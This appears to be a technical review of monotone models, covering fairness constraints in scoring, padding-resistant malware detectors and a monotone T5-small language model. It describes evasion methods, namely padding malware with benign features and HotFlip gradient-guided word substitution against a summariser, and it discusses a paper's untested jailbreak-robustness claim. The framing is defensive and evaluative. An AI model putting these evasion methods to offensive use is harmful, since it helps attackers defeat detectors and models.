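With 28 inputs, the constraints reduced the parity violation by about two thirds and left AUC unchanged. Poverty and student numbers alone give an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, so there was probably little predictive value to lose.

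The gaps were also small from the start. A violation of 0.00751 means that for every 1,000 proposals from each level, the poorer schools received at most 7.5 fewer favourable decisions. Wang and Gupta do not give the cut-off for a favourable decision, so it is hard to judge how much this gap matters. If the model favoured about 6% of proposals, the share that were truly exciting, the gap would be about an eighth of the average rate.

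The equal-opportunity violation fell from 0.00397 to 0.00331, a change too small to mean much. The test set was a fifth of the data and would contain about 7,300 exciting proposals, or roughly 1,800 per poverty level. If Wang and Gupta measured the violation on that set, the improvement amounts to one or two decisions in a poverty level of average size.

The constraints helped much more in the models with two inputs, where they almost eliminated both violations. Wang and Gupta attribute the difference to the ratios in their lemmas. When the only other input is the number of students, rich and poor schools probably look much alike, so C is close to 1. The schools can also differ in each of the other 26 inputs. The experiment therefore supports using the constraint to remove small, arbitrary penalties on poor schools, but provides no evidence that the constraint can close a large gap.

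### Misranking within a group

A score can also rank the whole population correctly and still misrank the members of one group. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, studied this problem in tools that shortlist candidates. They start from a calibrated score, which means that among people with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% are qualified. Suppose an employer's tool gives only two scores:

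| Score | Majority qualified | Minority qualified | Everyone qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60 of 100 |

The tool is calibrated, and people with the higher score are more likely to be qualified overall, but within the minority they are less likely to be. An employer that shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5 rejects the minority candidates who are 60% likely to be qualified and accepts those who are 40% likely.

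Okati and colleagues call a score within-group monotone if, in every group, people with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified. A monotonicity constraint doesn't guarantee this. The employer's score could increase with a single test result and still not be within-group monotone, because people with higher results could be more likely to be qualified in the majority but less likely in the minority. A model fitted to everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern.

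The proposed repair merges neighbouring scores until every group is in order. Everyone in a merged bin receives the bin's average score, so the tool stays calibrated and never reverses the original order of two people. The aim is to keep as many separate scores as possible. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does not always achieve this, as an example from the paper shows. The two groups are of equal size in every bin:

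| Share qualified | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The algorithm starts from the lowest score and merges the first two bins because group A's share falls between them. Group A's shares are now 30% and 80%, but group B's are 40% and 20%, so the algorithm has to merge everything into one bin. Merging the middle and high bins instead gives 40% and 50% in group A, and 20% and 40% in group B. The shares then rise with the score in both groups, and two scores remain. Okati and colleagues give an algorithm that always finds the best such grouping by building it from the best groupings of fewer bins.

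They tested the repair on US Census survey data covering about 3.2 million people, using employment as an imperfect stand-in for being qualified. With 15 possible scores, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens had a score at which this kind of misranking could harm them, compared with almost nobody born in the United States. Across the whole population, the share of people at risk rose with the number of possible scores, from under 5% with ten or fewer to more than 12% with 40.

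Some of these reversals are probably noise. Okati and colleagues estimated each group's rates from 50,000 people in total, or about 3,300 in each of 15 bins. A group making up 5% of the population would have about 170 people in each bin, and the difference between two bins would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Small groups and narrow bins would therefore show more reversals even if the true rates were always in the right order. The user can allow for this by setting a tolerance for each group, so that the algorithm ignores smaller reversals.

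The repair leaves the tool with fewer distinct scores, which makes it less able to separate the best candidates from the rest. The employer therefore needs a longer shortlist to expect the same number of qualified people. In simulated pools of 100 candidates with a target of five qualified people, the increase was small. Okati and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of a poor screening tool from the applicants to the employer, which seems right, since the employer chose the tool.

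Within-group monotonicity does not limit differences between groups. A score could undervalue every member of a minority by the same amount and still rank them perfectly among themselves. Within-group calibration would rule this out, because it requires a given score to mean the same chance of being qualified in every group. But merging bins often cannot achieve calibration within groups. If one group is undervalued at every score and each bin contains the same mix of groups, that group will still be undervalued in any merged bin.

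### Requiring monotonicity and parity together

A model can satisfy both a monotonicity constraint and statistical parity, but it may have to treat similar people very differently. In the university example, even if poor high achievers received the maximum score of 1, the university would have to give poor low achievers about 0.61, three times the score of rich low achievers, to raise the poor applicants' average to 0.65. The constraint allows this because it does not limit the size of the bonus. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes such unequal treatment as a frequent consequence of strict parity.

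Pursuing parity without the constraint has its own risk, since the penalty that Cole and Williamson tested led their model to punish better candidates. Recent work therefore combines the two requirements. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) does so for a credit scorecard, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. It fixes the sign of each weight, which makes the scorecard monotone, and limits how much the scores of two demographic groups may differ:

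Σₖ (P₀(k) − P₁(k)) × ln(P₀(k)/P₁(k)) ≤ ε,

where P₀(k) and P₁(k) are the shares of the two groups in score band k. The lender then chooses the scorecard that best separates good borrowers from bad ones within these limits. On 20,000 synthetic borrowers, the first reductions in the group difference cost little predictive power, while the strictest limits cost a great deal. The experiment has no version without the sign constraints, so it cannot show whether monotonicity makes parity more expensive.

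The paper expects most lenders to choose an ε between 0.5 and 2, but these limits are looser than they may appear. With two score bands, a limit of 2 would allow 82% of one group and 18% of the other to be in the better band. Even a limit of 0.5 would allow 67% and 33%. A lender should therefore also check approval rates directly, as the paper recommends.

Another approach adjusts the scores after training. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) moves the two groups' scores closer together without changing anyone's rank within their own group. Let q₁ and q₂ be the scores at the same rank in each group, such as the two medians, and let r₁ and r₂ be the groups' shares of the population. The adjusted scores are

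- group 1: r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₂ψ(q₁ − q₂)
- group 2: r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ − r₁ψ(q₁ − q₂)

where the function ψ determines how much of the gap remains. Suppose the groups are equally large, their medians are 0.7 and 0.4, and ψ halves every gap. The medians become 0.625 and 0.475.

Each group keeps its original order if ψ never decreases as the gap grows and never changes by more than the gap does. Suppose that between two ranks the original scores rise by a₁ in group 1 and a₂ in group 2. If the gap shrinks, ψ falls by at most a₂ − a₁, so group 1's adjusted score rises by at least r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ − r₂(a₂ − a₁) = a₁, which is not negative. If the gap grows or stays the same, every term in the change is at least zero. The same argument applies to group 2.

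A model that never penalised higher test scores before the adjustment therefore still does not penalise them within either group afterwards. But the university needs to know each applicant's group to calculate the score, and two applicants with identical records can receive different scores. This is the class resentment that Cole and Williamson wanted to avoid. An American lender could not use the method for race or sex.

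Proving parity with a solver would also require knowing how many people have each combination of inputs, so a proof for one population may not hold for another. The method Francobaldi and colleagues use to prove monotonicity doesn't need this information because it checks pairs of inputs.

*Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) applies a one-sided rule to rankings for a sensitive attribute measured on a scale, such as wealth. A person with a higher value should be no more likely to rank above a person with a lower value than below them. The algorithm starts from the ranking by score and swaps neighbours until the rule is met, changing the order of as few pairs as possible. The university's monotone model would fail this test badly, because a randomly chosen rich applicant outranks a randomly chosen poor one 81% of the time. Because the rule covers pairs of people who differ in achievement as well as wealth,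 it can reduce a gap that the monotonicity constraint leaves in place, but it can also require ranking a poor low achiever above a rich high achiever.

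## Resisting manipulated inputs in malware detectors and language models

People who build malware detectors have to expect inputs to be altered on purpose, whereas lenders can usually assume that most applicants' records are honest. Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom, and its developers often test new versions against antivirus products before releasing them. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the problem to spam filters. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that spammers could get messages past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. A malware detector has the same weakness if it counts harmless content in a file's favour.

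### Why padding cannot lower the score

Suppose a detector adds up points for what it finds in a program and raises an alarm at 4 or more. A program gets 3 points for rewriting hundreds of documents and 2 for launching itself whenever the computer starts, for a total of 5. If the detector also subtracts a point for each feature typical of harmless software, two such features lower the total to 3 and prevent the alarm. A monotone detector never subtracts points, so the total stays at 5 or rises.

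Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general argument. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, f the suspicion score and τ the alarm threshold. If every change available to the attacker leaves each feature the same or higher, and f is increasing in every feature, then a detected program P and any altered version P′ satisfy

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

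This holds for any number of changes, even if the attacker knows every model parameter. The slope limit of a Lipschitz network helps little here, because victims don't inspect a program's code and an attacker can add as much padding as they like.

The second inequality holds only if the detector caught the original program, so the guarantee doesn't cover malware the detector would have missed. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the training data. The condition on φ is about attackers and programs, so a solver that examines only the model cannot prove it. Someone has to go through the features and judge which ones an attacker could lower.

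### Selecting features that attackers can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, considered 13 categories of features of Windows programs and kept 8. Most of the 8 record actions, such as reading a file or starting a process. An attacker can easily add an action, but removing one may stop the malware from working. The researchers dropped categories that attackers can change freely in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

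They had to recode some of the features they kept:

- A digital signature identifies a program's publisher. Attackers can easily remove one but struggle to get one from a trusted publisher, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.
- A packer is a tool that hides a program's contents. Attackers can exchange one packer for another, which would switch one feature off and another on, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
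- Counts became a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 16 files, or at least 32. Extra activity can only switch these on, just as a later payment can only raise the cumulative counts in the credit example.

These judgements are about difficulty, and Incer and colleagues aim to make evasion harder, not impossible. The assumption about signatures has already proved unreliable. Microsoft describes several malware families signed with trusted certificates, often obtained by fraud. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only signatures from well-known publishers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data. Malware carrying such a signature would still get a lower score.

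### What the protection costs

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone XGBoost model on the roughly 100,000 features they had kept and an ordinary one on all 200,000. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The table shows the share of malware each model detected when it flagged about 1% of harmless programs as malicious.

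| Date | Monotone | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| July 2013 | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| November 2013 | 61.6% | 73.7% |
| February 2014 | 56.7% | 69.3% |
| June 2014 | 57.2% | 76.9% |
| Average | 61.9% | 74.6% |

They call the average gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security." This gap combines the effect of monotonicity with the effect of using only half the features. An ordinary model trained on the monotone model's 100,000 features would have separated the two.

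Both models quickly became less accurate. By June 2014, the monotone model trained in March 2013 detected only 44% of malware, with 4.6% false alarms, and the ordinary model detected 47%, with 3.8% false alarms. The constraint protects against altered versions of malware that the model already detects, but new malware may have different features.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for everyday use. About half of the programs in the tests were malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with these average rates that scanned 100,000 files would catch 62 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

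A defender can recover most of the lost detection by running both models and raising an alarm if either one does. In one pair, the monotone model alone detected 56% of malware, and the two together detected 73% with 1.1% false alarms. Padding could hide at most the 17% that only the other model caught.

### Use by antivirus companies

Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018, when it added monotone logistic regression models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. By about 2019 it was using three of them, and one was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. The monotone models detected less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft ran both.

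The 200,000 devices are evidence that the extra model was useful, but they don't measure how much of the benefit came from resisting padding, since any sufficiently different model would catch some malware that the others miss. Microsoft also combines its models using another learned model, instead of simply raising an alarm whenever any one of them does. The guarantee therefore holds for the whole system only if an alarm from a monotone model is enough to trigger an overall alarm, whatever the other models output.

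*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes a monotonic model that classifies a program while it runs, using a log of its actions. An ordinary model's suspicion score can rise and then fall as harmless actions appear in the log. In the monotonic model, a new entry can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so the antivirus software can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The researchers made the model monotonic by replacing weights with their absolute values and summarising patterns in the log by their maximum, because a new entry can lower an average but not a maximum.

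On 1.2 million complete logs, the best monotone model had an AUC of 0.9938, compared with 0.999998 for the ordinary one. This means the monotone model ranked the malicious program below the harmless one in about 6 of every 1,000 pairs, and the ordinary model did so in about 2 of every million.

The monotone model did better, however, in a test of live use, where the researchers took each program's highest score at any point in its run. Its AUC stayed the same because its highest score is always its last. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.511 on a sample of 1,000 logs, barely better than guessing, because it often suspected harmless programs until it had seen enough harmless actions. Chistyakov and colleagues had trained the ordinary model only on complete logs, but they argue that training on partial logs would not help because it is unclear how to label malware that has not yet done anything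 harmful.

In one ransomware log, the monotone model's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. These were laboratory tests, and the paper doesn't report a deployment.

### Verifying more than monotonicity

Dropping every feature that attackers can change in both directions throws away useful evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, keep such features but limit their influence. Besides monotonicity, they define four properties, each of which must hold for every possible input:

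- **Stability:** changing one chosen feature moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **High confidence:** changing features that are cheap to alter cannot reverse a confident verdict of "malicious".
- **Redundancy:** to reverse a confident verdict, an attacker who changes only cheap features must alter at least one in each of several groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to any or all of the features move the score only slightly.

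The high-confidence property guarantees that if the model gives an input at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changes that are easy for an attacker to make cannot get it classified as benign. The model classifies an input as malicious if its score F is at least zero, and it converts F into a probability with the sigmoid. A probability of 98% corresponds to F = ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89, so the property holds if easy changes can never lower F by more than 3.89.

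The classifier adds up the values of all the rules whose conditions hold. As in COMET, a solver finds violations and training corrects them, but here the two steps repeat until no violations remain. In one example, the classifier detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and a site with more background tasks should look more suspicious. The first model gave a site 1.39 points with one task but 1.25 with three. Chen and colleagues then required the value for three tasks to be at least as large as the value for one, and retraining set both to 1.32.

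Market prices determined the direction of some of the monotonicity constraints. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with more followers cost more. The researchers therefore let an account's suspicion score fall, but not rise, as its follower count increased, since a spammer would have to pay for more followers to get a lower score. This protection would weaken if followers became cheap.

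A spam-account classifier with all five properties had a 5.4% lower detection rate and a 0.1% higher false-positive rate than an ordinary XGBoost model. But the classifier used only 15 features, and its training procedure can end without finding one that has all five properties, so the result is weak evidence about malware detectors with 100,000 features.

### When additions lower a feature

A monotone model offers no protection if padding can lower its inputs. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, includes the share of each byte value in a file. If a value makes up 50 of 100 bytes and someone adds 100 bytes with other values, its share falls from 50% to 25%. A detector that treats a high share as suspicious will lower its score, even though the file still contains all its original bytes.

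Gimenez and colleagues measured the effect by running eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each model had detected. They compared EMBER's several thousand features with 40 features they chose by hand because attackers would find them hard to lower. "Resisted" is the share of samples for which all eight attacks failed to evade detection.

| Model | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER | AUC, hand-picked | Resisted, hand-picked |
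|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotone network | 0.874 | 71.5% | 0.690 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% | 0.762 | 100% |

With EMBER, the monotone models were no more robust than the ordinary ones and detected malware less well. With the hand-picked features, the monotone models resisted every attack, but so did the ordinary neural network, which had a much higher AUC. In this experiment, the choice of features mattered more than the constraint. However, the ordinary network was tested against only eight attacks, each limited to one minute, while the monotone models' guarantee covers every attack that cannot lower feature values.

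Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitably transformed features. For instance, the detector's own verdict can be the only feature. If no available change can turn "malicious" into "benign", that feature can only rise. So monotonicity does not in principle exclude any robust detector, but the result does not help in finding good features.

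Their system ERDALT tries to learn the features from examples of attacks. If attackers replace one function call with an equivalent one, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone model can safely use the sum. ERDALT learns such sums in a linear layer and passes them to a monotone network. It resisted 96.0% of attacks with an AUC of 0.930. The researchers also tried removing every feature that the example attacks had lowered and training an ordinary random forest on the rest. This simpler method did better on both measures, with an AUC of 0.952 and no successful attacks, but it has no guarantee against attacks designed specifically for it.

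### Keeping the strongest evidence

The newest design, MalSets, changes how a detector combines its evidence. Herzog and colleagues represent an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A network converts each string s into a list of numbers v(s). The detector keeps the largest value in each position, and a final layer with non-negative weights turns these maxima into a score:

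f(S) = w · max v(s) + b, with the maximum over all strings s in the app S.

Suppose an app has two strings with values (3, 0) and (1, 2), so the maxima by position are (3, 2). If an attacker adds a string with values (−5, 1), the maxima don't change. An ordinary network's first layer would sum the values, and the totals would go from (4, 2) to (−1, 3), so the harmless string would cancel the evidence in the first position. Adding strings can never lower a maximum, so only the final layer needs a sign restriction, and the network that interprets the strings can have weights of either sign. That network can also process strings that first appeared after training, whereas earlier detectors ignore anything outside a fixed list.

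The researchers trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The full dataset contains 224,965 apps. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | Without constraint | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
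| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

In the strongest attack, the attacker knew the whole model but could only add content. This attack succeeded with at least 96% of the malware that each unconstrained detector in the table had caught, but never succeeded against a monotone detector. The constraint still reduced MalSets' F1 by a fifth, nearly the same proportion as for the linear model, so MalSets leads mainly because its F1 was higher without the constraint.

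Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when they could use every string.

Retraining on attacked malware narrowed the gap between the two versions. When the monthly updates included altered apps, the unconstrained version scored 36.7 and the monotone version 38.4. The unconstrained version fell to 30.3 when attackers also altered apps to make them unlikely to be chosen for labelling. Choosing MalSets alone would therefore reduce detection for a defender who expects little manipulation but improve it for one who expects determined attackers. The guarantee covers only added features, so attackers who can remove or disguise malicious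 features may still evade detection.

### Monotone layers in a language model

Herzog and colleagues also tried constraining only the output layer of an ordinary neural network. The strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added content could lower the values that reached that layer. The first attempt to use monotonicity against manipulated text has a similar weakness.

*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, by Patrick Cooper and three colleagues, modifies T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Like other transformers, it alternates between attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. The representation h is a list of 512 numbers. The new feed-forward layers compute

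F(h) = h + A†g(Ah).

Each row of the fixed matrix A is a direction meant to capture some aspect of meaning, such as how severe a described risk is. Ah measures h along these directions, g is a small network with non-negative weights, and A† converts the result of g back into a change in h. Since AA† is the identity matrix,

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

If h′ is at least as high as h in every chosen direction, neither term on the right can be lower for h′, so the layer preserves the order.

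For example, suppose the representation h has two numbers instead of 512, and the layer uses a single direction, A = (0.6, 0.8). If h = (1, 2), its measurement Ah is 2.2. If g(2.2) = 0.5, the layer adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and returns (1.3, 2.4), whose measurement is 2.7. A representation that started above 2.2 would end at 2.7 or higher.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the model as a whole is not monotone. They deliberately leave attention and normalisation (a step that rescales h) unconstrained, because a word such as "not" has to be able to reverse a meaning. Either step can therefore reverse the order between one feed-forward layer and the next.

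The security argument for malware detectors also doesn't apply to language models. It assumes that attackers can only raise the inputs, but replacing one word with another can raise or lower Ah, so even a fully monotone language model would be vulnerable to word substitution.

### What the word-substitution test measured

The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary and a monotone version of T5-small on the same summarisation data. They attacked both with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose up to five words to replace. They counted an attack as successful if it increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reference summary, by more than 10%, though another passage in the paper defines success as a 10% fall in summary quality. They also measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's summary and a human-written one, without any attack.

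| Model | Attacks that succeeded (of 100) | Average rise in loss | ROUGE-L (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69 | 0.42 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary | 63 | 0.35 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone | 19 | 0.14 | 24.2 |

The fall from 63 to 19 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of articles, and the small loss of summary quality is within the margin of error. However, the results come from one trained model of each kind, so they don't show whether another monotone model would do as well. Repeating the attack with two more random seeds doesn't settle this, because the identical results suggest only that the attack involves no randomness.

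The monotone model also had a higher loss before the attack. Dividing each model's average rise in loss by its average percentage rise (16.2% for the ordinary model and 5.2% for the monotone one) gives starting losses of about 2.2 and 2.7. The attack raised these to roughly 2.5 and 2.8, so the ordinary model still predicted the reference summaries better, although its loss rose more.

Monotonicity also may not have caused the improvement. The new layers differ from the old ones in more than the signs of their weights, since g receives only the measurements along the chosen directions. A fair comparison would compare the new model against one that has the same layers but unrestricted weights in g. The paper describes two ways to choose the directions but does not report which ones the tested model used.

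Cooper and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to HotFlip to the weak gradients that non-negative weights can cause. But HotFlip needs gradients to find damaging words, so it may fail even though those words still exist. An attack that tried substitutions without using gradients, or reused words that had worked against the ordinary model, could show whether the weakness was removed or only hidden. The explanation also fails for ReLU, which does not saturate for large inputs.

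The only other attack in the study added the same short phrase to every input and raised the loss of all three models by less than 1%, too little to compare their robustness. The paper nevertheless claims greater robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. It does not test jailbreaks, and making a summary worse is a different task from overcoming a refusal.

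### Monotonicity in preference training

Language-model researchers also use "monotonicity" in a different sense from the one used so far, to describe how a model responds to its training data. In preference training, people choose the better of two responses, and the model learns to give it the higher score. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on such choices and found that the preferred response's score sometimes fell after a training step, although one might expect each choice to raise it.

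This can happen because the usual loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the preferred response's score drops from 2.0 to 1.8 and the other's drops from 1.5 to 1.0, the difference grows from 0.5 to 0.8 and the loss, −ln(sigmoid(difference)), still falls from 0.47 to 0.37.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that the difference, at least, moves in the right direction under certain conditions. Let D = s_y − s_z be the preferred response's score minus the other's, and ℓ(D) the loss for one comparison. Start from parameters that minimise the total loss, with a positive definite matrix H of second derivatives, and add one comparison with a tiny weight ε. To a first approximation, the scores change as follows:

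- difference: −ε ℓ′(D) ∇Dᵀ H⁻¹ ∇D
- preferred response: −ε ℓ′(D) ∇s_yᵀ H⁻¹ (∇s_y − ∇s_z)

Since a larger difference reduces the loss, ℓ′(D) is negative, and the change in the difference cannot be negative. The second expression has no fixed sign. If the two responses are similar, a parameter change that lowers the score or probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. Some training methods therefore use a loss that also depends on that value for the preferred response alone.
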